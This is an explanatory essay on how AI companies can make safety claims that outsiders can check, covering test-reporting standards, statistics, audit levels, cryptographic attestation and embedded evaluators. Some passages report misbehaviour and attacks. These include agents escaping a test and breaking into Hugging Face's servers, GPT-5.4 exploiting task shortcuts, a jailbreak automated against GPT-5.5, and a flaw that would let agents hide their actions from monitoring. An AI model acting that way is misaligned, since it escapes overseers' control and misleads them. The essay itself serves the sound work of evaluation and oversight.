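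Reputation could give a company a reason to be honest. *The Confidence Game* cites a 1985 result by Sobel that a sender who deals with the same receiver repeatedly may communicate more honestly to build credibility. A company that expects to publish dozens of system cards has more to lose from a lie than one that expects to publish only one. But the sender weighs future reputation against the immediate reward for lying, which can be very large. A company might tell the truth about twenty minor models and then lie about the one its survival depends on.

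In the paper's model, honesty and ability are separate traits. That seems right for AI companies too, since a sincere company can still be wrong about its own systems. Concern for reputation can even discourage honesty if a team most wants to look competent, because admitting a mistake would make it look less so.

A record of accuracy is evidence of both honesty and competence, since dishonesty and incompetence each produce false claims. Suppose outsiders check a random sample of 20 of a company's claims and all 20 are correct. The outsiders can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of the company's claims of that kind are false. This is useful but hardly conclusive, and accuracy on easy claims is weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones. A company that reports its benchmark scores accurately may still misjudge whether its model is deceptive. The record also has to come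 from claims that somebody could check, so outsiders can't learn that a company deserves trust if it publishes no evidence.

Admissions against interest are the easiest attestations to believe, because a company has little reason to announce falsely that its safeguard has failed. If it would admit failure with probability 0.30 when the safeguard doesn't work and 0.02 when it does, an admission should cut the reader's confidence that the safeguard works from 70 to about 13 percent, even if the company releases no transcripts. Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had not covered some contractor traffic is credible for this reason.

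However, some apparent admissions serve the company. "Our model is dangerously good at hacking" is a warning, but it also advertises the model's abilities to customers and investors. A company might confess to a small fault to gain credibility for a larger claim, or disclose an incident because a journalist was about to report it. Even an honest admission is evidence mainly about the fault it describes.

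### How people respond to verified claims

Most Americans say they want independent checks on AI safety. Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans thought independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release, while 37 percent thought each company should. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89 percent of US adults supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before deployment.

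Experiments suggest that verification has much less effect on how people behave. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let a financial advisor invest some of it. One group read about an AI advisor with no quality assurance, and another read about one certified by TÜV, a German certifier known for inspecting cars. A third group read that a formal mathematical proof had shown that the AI worked correctly, and a fourth read about a certified human advisor.

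On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the AI without any assurance, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Average investments, in the same order, were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000. Tausch and colleagues had predicted that order, but these differences could also easily be due to chance.

The proof did make people think they understood the advisor better. They rated their understanding at 3.30 out of 5 for the proven AI and 2.95 for the AI without assurance, although a short description of a proof explains little about how an AI works. This is a mild version of what Paris and colleagues fear, since people felt they understood more but had no way to check whether they did.

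Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the advisor had gained 10 percent a year for five years or lost 3 percent a year. This changed people's trust much more than the certificate or the proof had. Past results are a reasonable way to judge a financial advisor, up to a point, but a poor way to judge protection against rare disasters, because a safeguard with a one-in-fifty chance of failing each year will usually get through its first ten years without failing.

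The study used imaginary money, and its descriptions contained warnings that may have weakened the effect. For instance, people who read about the certificate also read that it did not ensure the AI functioned correctly. The study could also have missed a small effect. Tausch and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results, including a study in which seals on shopping websites did increase trust.

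The identity of the issuer may explain some of the variation. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally didn't change people's trust, but people who trusted the institution behind a seal also trusted the AI more. Of all the seals in the study, participants understood seals for verification the least and wanted them the most. They seem to have treated a seal as testimony from its issuer.

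People also respond to how a company presents itself. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) varied the descriptions of AI companies and found that transparency and benevolence increased trust the most. Following external standards also helped. Technical performance mattered less because participants assumed that the technology worked well enough for their needs. Transparency in this experiment meant giving clear explanations, which is much less demanding than publishing evidence. A company could gain the public's trust by explaining its malware filter clearly, without releasing any transcripts.

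## What must be published for an outsider to check a claim?

An outsider needs more than a clear explanation to check a claim, even though a clear explanation may win people's trust. To check the claim "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts," for example, an outsider would need the prompts, the rules for judging replies, the judging procedure and the exact model version. Vishwarupe and colleagues use almost the same claim, about a public set of prompts called HarmBench, to show what developers tend to leave out. Typically, the developer withholds the prompts, omits the instructions to graders and doesn't justify its threshold.

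The company could publish the record below instead. The model and its results are invented.

| Item | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Wording and scope | Version 4.1 refused 188 of 200 requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Each request was one message in English. |
| Version and safeguards | The version released on March 2, 2026, with the product's output filter on |
| Prompts | 29 of the 200, drawn at random, with the model's replies, and a count of all 200 by topic |
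| Settings and budget | One attempt per prompt, no tools, replies of up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Scoring | A reply is a refusal only if it gives no usable help. An AI grader scored all 200 replies and agreed with human experts on 98 of a random 100. |
| Threshold | Fixed on February 10: the lower end of the exact 95 percent interval must be at least 85 percent |
| Counts and uncertainty | 188 refusals and 12 harmful answers, or 94 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 90 to 97 percent. The model also refused 9 of 200 harmless requests. |
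| Exclusions and failed runs | 12 more prompts got no reply because of server errors. There were no other runs. |
| What would overturn the claim | 42 or more harmful answers when someone else sends 200 new prompts of the same kind |
| Expiry | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the company retrains the model, changes the filter or adds tools |

### From the wording to the score

The original sentence defines neither "harmful" nor "refuses", and it could cover any language and any kind of attacker. The new wording covers much less, but an outsider can tell what would make it false. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a wording mistake in an invented example, where a developer claims that safety training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71 to 94 percent, which is an increase. A reader can spot the mistake because the claim includes both numbers.

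A refusal rate also needs a comparison, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The record therefore includes harmless requests. A comparison can also make test scores more informative. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human experts' scores and found that Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

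The company must also say which model version it tested and with which safeguards. One system card confirms that the final rounds of testing used the released version, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Safeguards should be on when the claim is about refusals and off when it is about dangerous knowledge, which refusals would hide. But the version without safeguards isn't always more capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous knowledge, notes that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two such tests with its safeguards than without, and recommends testing both ways.

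Test settings can change a score greatly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work to preserve the important parts. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should report such a score as the result for that harness and budget, because the model may be capable of more.

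Question format matters too. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which they had to pick one right answer. Reed and colleagues note that on the harder version recommended by the test's makers, where a model must find every right answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Someone who read only OpenAI's result could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

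The number of attempts is especially important for a refusal claim. One developer scored hacking challenges on 12 attempts but often allowed only one attempt at self-improvement tasks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Small chances add up, as with the malware filter, so someone who made 12 independent attempts would have about a 52 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the invented model.

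A skilled attacker could get past safeguards that stop plain requests. The AI Security Institute's experts found a single jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding software, to build a program that applied the jailbreak automatically. The invented model's 94 percent gives little assurance against such an attack, because the testers sent only plain requests.

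OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models' capabilities through its own harness, Codex, because many users will use the models that way. This is a sensible minimum, but METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggested that a developer's harness may not bring out a model's best performance.

Grader errors can matter when only 6 percent of replies are harmful. The AI grader in the example disagreed with experts on 2 percent of replies, or about 4 in 200. If all four errors were in the same direction, the true refusal rate on these prompts would be 92 or 96 percent. If the grader disagreed with people 8 percent of the time, as in Vishwarupe and colleagues' imaginary panel review, about 16 replies would be in doubt and the rate could be as low as 86 percent. The company should publish how often the grader mistook harmful answers for refusals. McCaslin and colleagues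 also want it to name the grading model, because AI graders can favour models from their own family.

The company in the example fixed its threshold before testing, as R-BED requires. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. The company should also choose its statistical formula in advance. For 188 refusals in 200, the exact method gives an interval from 89.8 to 96.9 percent, while a common shortcut gives 90.7 to 97.3 percent. If the lower end had to be at least 90 percent, the model would fail by the exact method and pass by the shortcut.

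Both formulas assume 200 independent trials. Suppose the company had instead written 50 requests and reworded each one four ways. If the correlation between versions of the same request were 0.5, the 200 prompts would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval would then run from roughly 86 to 98 percent, so the model would only just pass at 85 percent.

The 12 lost replies could change the verdict. If they had all been harmful answers, the model would have refused 188 of 212 prompts, or 89 percent, and the lower end of the interval would be about 84 percent, just below the threshold. OpenAI gives a real case in which reviewing individual attempts changed a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successful attempts, and correcting for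 these cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

Outsiders can judge their own results against the entry on what would overturn the claim. If someone else sent 200 new prompts and got 42 harmful answers, the whole 95 percent interval for the refusal rate would be below 85 percent. A result of 30 harmful answers would be worrying but inconclusive. By publishing the number in advance, the company makes it harder to dismiss a bad result as a fluke.

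The claim should lapse if the system changes, but some changes affect only part of the evidence. In Srivastava's R-BED framework, evaluators list what each piece of evidence depends on, so adding a filter would not invalidate a test of the model without one. If a company builds its product on another firm's model, its claim also needs a fixed expiry date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that the supplier may update the model without notice. The company might then not know that its evidence is out of date.

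### What do zero failures prove?

Suppose the model had refused all 200 prompts. This wouldn't show that it never gives harmful answers, only that it probably does so rarely on prompts of this kind. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that probability down to 5 percent:

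n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3 million |

The number of clean trials needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by that rate. Two hundred clean trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1.5 percent. If the product received a million similar requests a month, it could still give almost 15,000 harmful answers in that month.

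Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent need 2,995 trials if they see no failures, and about 4,740 in total if they see one. After a failure, they can't just fix the problem case and restart the count from zero on the same model.

A company can easily cheat by restarting a test until the model passes. A model that fails 10 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure, but if the company makes 20 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62 percent. The record should therefore include every run the company started.

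### Tools for organising the record

Researchers have designed several forms for this kind of information. A company could combine them, because they cover different parts of the record.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a claim inventory for NeurIPS papers that lists every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, researchers would identify the evidence needed to check it, its disclosure tier and any uncertainty. They would also describe its scope: the model version, the test environment, the components running at the time and the reasons the result may not carry over to real use. A checklist includes a confidence interval for every numerical safety claim. But neither the inventory nor the checklist includes what result would overturn a claim, and NeurIPS does not require either one.

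STREAM goes into much more detail about each test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, the effort to bring out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with people and the interpretation. Most criteria have a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. For example, to get half a point for checking an AI grader, a developer must disclose whether anyone compared it with human experts or another grader. Full credit usually requires a statistic for how well they agreed.

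The STREAM standard grades how thoroughly a developer describes a test, so a very poor test could get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues designed it this way, and warn readers not to use it to judge whether a model is safe. The current version covers only question-and-answer and similar benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Most of its criteria would also suit a refusal test, but it has no criterion for an expiry date.

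*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people who run a test. It proposes that evaluators disclose their expertise, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The card should also cover what they tested and how, when the results will become obsolete, and whether they will repeat the test. Evaluators must justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

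Existing reports contain little of this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.86. Only seven reports had any information on access and resources, only three had any on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and none scored 2 in either category. The standards were low, because an evaluator could score 2 for review by saying that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

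*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for recording defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might fail. The form helps with the entry on what would overturn a claim. It covers what the problem is, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how to deal with it. It also has a version number, a date and a status, such as "open" or "mitigated".

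Their main example is a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. The safety argument assumes that the sensors can make up for one another's mistakes, but poor calibration can make their errors reinforce each other. In two of eight test flights, the drone was slow to take evasive action. The card lists a partial fix that some drones can't use, and leaves the problem open. A card for the refusal claim might read, "Unless the attacker writes in a language other than English", followed by any test results in other languages.

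Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters were too vague to help, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company documents trivial problems and leaves out serious ones to make its safety argument look robust. They designed the cards for physical systems controlled by software and have not yet studied how practitioners use them, so there is no evidence that AI developers would fill them in honestly or well.

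### Two claims from system cards

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show how closely developers' existing practices matched the standard, not whether they use it. The three were among the most detailed reports at the time, though newer ones may be better.

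One of the better-documented claims is o3's score on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 4's score on a private test of knowledge about biological weapons is less well documented.

| Item | o3 on ProtocolQA | Claude Opus 4 on bioweapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI explained that it had made multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic | Anthropic named the subject, including steps in turning an agent into a weapon, but not the kinds of task |
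| Questions | Adapted from a published test by the research group FutureHouse; no example | A private set of 33; no example |
| Test settings | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Not specified | Not specified |
| STREAM criteria met at least partly | 11 of 20 | No more than 11 of 23 |

An outsider could make FutureHouse's questions open-ended and try to get a similar result for o3. The attempt would be imperfect without OpenAI's exact questions and settings, but a large discrepancy would be worth investigating. They could do very little to check the Claude result. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the test measured recalling facts about weapons or planning how to make one, which is much more worrying. The test was also small. If a model got 17 of 33 questions right, the 95 percent interval would run from about a third to more than two-thirds.

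OpenAI's reporting was not consistently better. Its o3 report met only 8 of 22 applicable criteria for another test, which involved long answers about biological threats. Even the ProtocolQA claim met only slightly more than half of the applicable criteria, so it falls well short of the invented record.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they might be inclined to find it useful. As precautions, two of them scored the report separately for most tests before the group settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

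Developers could easily make much of the improvement by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's abilities, and specifying what would disprove the conclusion.

### Corrections and dead links

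Outsiders need a way to report mistakes in a record, so Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to publish contact information. Suppose a reader finds that three of the 188 refusals contain working instructions for fraud. The company should change the count to 185 of 200, or 92.5 percent, with an interval of about 88 to 96 percent. It should keep the old figure visible so that anyone who quoted 94 percent doesn't seem to have made it up. It should also date the change, explain the error and confirm that the model still passes.

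Some changes require new tests. OpenAI notes that when METR expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken a change in the measurement for a change in the models.

A web link can also stop working or lead to a different version of a document. STREAM reduces this problem by giving credit only for information in the model report. For example, a developer gets no credit for comparing its model with people if the human scores are only in the paper that introduced the test. This makes reports longer, but readers can still find the main facts if another website disappears.

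Large files still have to go elsewhere. The company could put them in a permanent archive, as ACM requires for its Available badge, and print each file's cryptographic fingerprint in the report. A reader could then confirm that a copy from any source matches the original. For complete safety arguments, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes a shared registry that would preserve validated versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes. These measures would not help a reader rerun a test on a model that the company has withdrawn.

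### Cost and leaked test questions

Most of the invented record consists of facts that the testers must already have, such as the model version and the number of failed runs, but developers may still object that the paperwork would slow them down. McCaslin and colleagues tried to design STREAM so that a team that already tests rigorously would need little extra effort. They found that a few sentences could satisfy many of the criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full claim inventory could take several hours. Both groups are promoting their own proposals, and neither estimate comes from timing developers at work.

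Extra trials and expert graders are the expensive parts, and it makes sense to spend more on them when more depends on the claim. A few hundred trials may be enough if the company only wants to show that version 4.1 refuses more fraud requests than version 4.0. To argue that a model almost never helps with weapons, it would need thousands of trials and experts who can recognise a dangerous answer. A company that can't afford this can make a weaker claim.

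A more serious objection is that publishing test prompts makes it more likely that the next model will be trained on them. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it tries to solve it.

Developers should still publish at least one prompt. Reed and colleagues argue that even one example shows readers what a test is like while preserving most of the benefit of secrecy, and that developers can black out dangerous details. But a developer may choose a flattering example. STREAM gives full credit only if the developer also discloses whether the example is representative, though readers still have to trust the developer's answer.

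A random sample is better, and the formula for clean trials gives its size. If an outsider draws 29 of the 200 prompts at random and all 29 are clear and relevant, readers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of the whole set are defective. The company publishes those 29 and keeps the other 171 private. In the next test, it can compare the model's refusal rates on the published and unpublished prompts. If the model does much better on the published ones, they have probably leaked into its training, and the company should replace them.

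## What can be done when the evidence cannot be published?

The best-known reason for keeping evidence secret is that people could misuse it. A company can publish 29 requests for help with fraud without doing much harm, but publishing 29 prompts that got a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent would be reckless. Security is another reason, because details of a company's defences help people who want to steal its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. Test records may contain users' private conversations, and a training method can be very valuable to a competitor. Sometimes privacy law or export controls limit who may see the material.

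A company with an embarrassing result can give all the same reasons, so readers need some way to decide which redactions to accept.

### When is a redaction justified?

When a company withholds text, readers can still ask what it removed, why, who has read it, and whether it affects the conclusion. Suppose the developer of the malware filter withholds the 60 requests that got through. "We have omitted some details for security reasons" barely answers these questions. A better notice would be: "We removed the text of 60 requests because each one still gets past the filter. An outside evaluator read them all and found that 11 produced working ransomware. Our conclusion depends on that number, which readers can't check."

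The reason for withholding evidence also has to apply to the specific material withheld. The danger of misuse justifies withholding the 60 requests, but not their number. Readers have reason to be suspicious if a company publishes the good results of a test and cites security only to withhold the bad ones. Some reasons stop applying over time, since a flaw that is dangerous to describe today may be harmless to describe once the company has fixed it.

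A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows how little the public may learn when the evidence is private. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the system between July 21 and August 11, 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

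OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. If the vulnerabilities are patched, security is now a weaker reason for withholding the details, although the 61 pages may describe other sensitive systems.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has negotiated better terms for its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers learn whether a redaction matters without seeing what was removed.

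### Four levels of audit

An auditor can examine secret evidence on the public's behalf, but audits can range from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Ability to detect deception |
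|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Heavy | Cannot detect intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Lower, because the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly | May catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment |
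| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Low, because the auditor verifies everything important | Can detect most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams, in addition to the access above | Minimal, because the auditor assumes that the company may cheat | Can detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but perhaps not a wholly new trick |

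An AAL-1 auditor of the malware filter could send it thousands of new requests, but would mostly take the company's word that customers get the same filter. An AAL-2 auditor would check that claim, rerun some of the company's own tests and ask staff how they decided to release the product. An AAL-3 auditor would still be auditing the filter six months later, when an engineer might loosen it. An AAL-4 auditor would also look for a second, unfiltered version that the company had not disclosed.

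The paper, published in January 2026, described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in it. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, and gave possible dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if serious investment began soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

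The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of its authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in demand for them. They nevertheless acknowledge that the cheaper levels are unlikely to detect fraud.

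Higher levels also cover more of the company. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the overall risk. For example, the malware filter could be excellent while the model's weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

### What an auditor has to publish

An auditor who writes only "We have seen the evidence and are satisfied" has added a second attestation to the company's. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a full report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The report should also list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

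The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The paper's minimum for everyone else is a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. This seems too little, because readers of the summary couldn't see weaknesses in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey showed how weak that reasoning can be.

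A public report on the malware filter could include the reasoning without revealing any dangerous requests:

"Over five weeks we sent the filter 2,000 requests of our own, and it blocked 1,930. We confirmed that customers get this version. The company would not show us its records of real attacks, so we have no opinion on how the filter performs against determined criminals. The company paid us a fixed fee and removed two sentences from this report, neither of which affects our conclusion."

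Readers would still have to trust the auditor about the 1,930 blocks. But they would know what the auditor had measured and what the conclusion left out, and a second auditor could show that the first was wrong.

### Fixing a document with a hash

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. The simplest tool is a hash, the cryptographic fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. A company can use this to prove that it didn't move its safety threshold after seeing the results:

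1. Before testing, the company writes down its test plan, including the highest failure rate it will tolerate.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, calculates the hash and publishes only the hash, somewhere with a reliable date.
3. After testing, it releases the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches.

Without the random number, someone who knew the wording of the plan could try every threshold from 1 to 100 percent until one gave the right hash.

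A match proves that the file existed by that date and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true or that it was the only file. A company could publish hashes of five plans, each with a different threshold, and later release only the plan whose threshold it met. A numbered public list of the company's hashes would expose this, as long as the company had to account for every plan it never released.

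Hashes are also useful for documents that must stay secret permanently. A regulator and an auditor can each calculate the hash of the file they received and confirm that the company showed them the same version.

### Running a test in protected hardware

A hash can't show that a test took place. A company may not want to hand over its model for testing, and the auditor may not want to hand over the questions in case the company trains on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that keeps both the model and the questions secret. It uses an enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer. Even the computer's operator can't read the enclave's memory.

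1. The enclave starts up from publicly known software and creates encryption keys. The hardware signs a record of the software and of the public key.
2. The company and the auditor each check the signature. The company then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score.
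4. It calculates hashes of the model, the code and the questions, signs a statement linking them to the score, and sends the statement to a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave checks it against the hash in the log and stops if they differ. The customer gets a signed statement with each reply.

If the hardware is sound, the statement in the log proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The customer's statement proves that the reply came from the same model.

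A signature can show which test ran on which model, but not whether the test was good. The signature on the 97 percent score would be just as valid if all 2,000 malware requests were ten years out of date. Good tests are also scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood's Alex Mallen says it is very hard to make sure that evaluators can learn much from results beyond the exact settings they tested.

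Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which for this prototype was Amazon's cloud business. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which signature to believe, but it would also give attackers more chances to steal the model or the questions. The protocol also doesn't defend against someone cutting the connection, so a company might keep a bad score out of the log.

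Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for such models. Part of the gap arose because the two versions could handle different amounts of text at once. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

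| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's conclusion gives the second figure as 21.7, but according to its own prices, that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. If each of the 2,000 malware requests got a 500-token reply, the test would cost about $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU. The delay would be a bigger problem, since one enclave would need more than six days and the GPU less than an hour and a half.

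Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such GPUs, but only on small systems not in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, so some tests may already be practical.

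### Zero-knowledge proofs

A simple game shows how a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone of a claim without revealing the secret. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't. She looks again and says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

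A company that cannot publish an AI model's weights can first publish a hash of them. It then runs the model on the auditor's questions and generates a mathematical proof that weights with that hash produce the reported score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

This proves that the company calculated the score correctly from the model it had committed to, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. But Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. In the usual set-up, the company also sees the questions, because it runs the model itself. The proof doesn't show which model customers get unless the company provides a new proof with every reply. Luck and colleagues showed that a company can also prepare a model to do well on the audit and badly afterwards.

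### Who pays, and who controls access?

People still have to choose the questions and the systems to examine when using these tools, and they often work for an organisation that depends on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* says an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but adds that an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. In other industries, regulators and professional bodies often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditing firm's fees. The paper says this limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier companies.

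Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that a firm shouldn't evaluate a lab from the inside if it has other significant business with that lab. Accenture may do honest work, but a critical report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

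Even an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer needs access to its systems. After the government-run AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

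METR acknowledges in its notes on independence that the right to block publication also matters. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains an unusual version of this right. Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule could keep rumours out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

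### Embedded evaluators

Companies have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations. The table combines its plans with the evaluators' own descriptions.

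| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is not yet settled |
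| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings will be public |

This is much more than most outside testers have had. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

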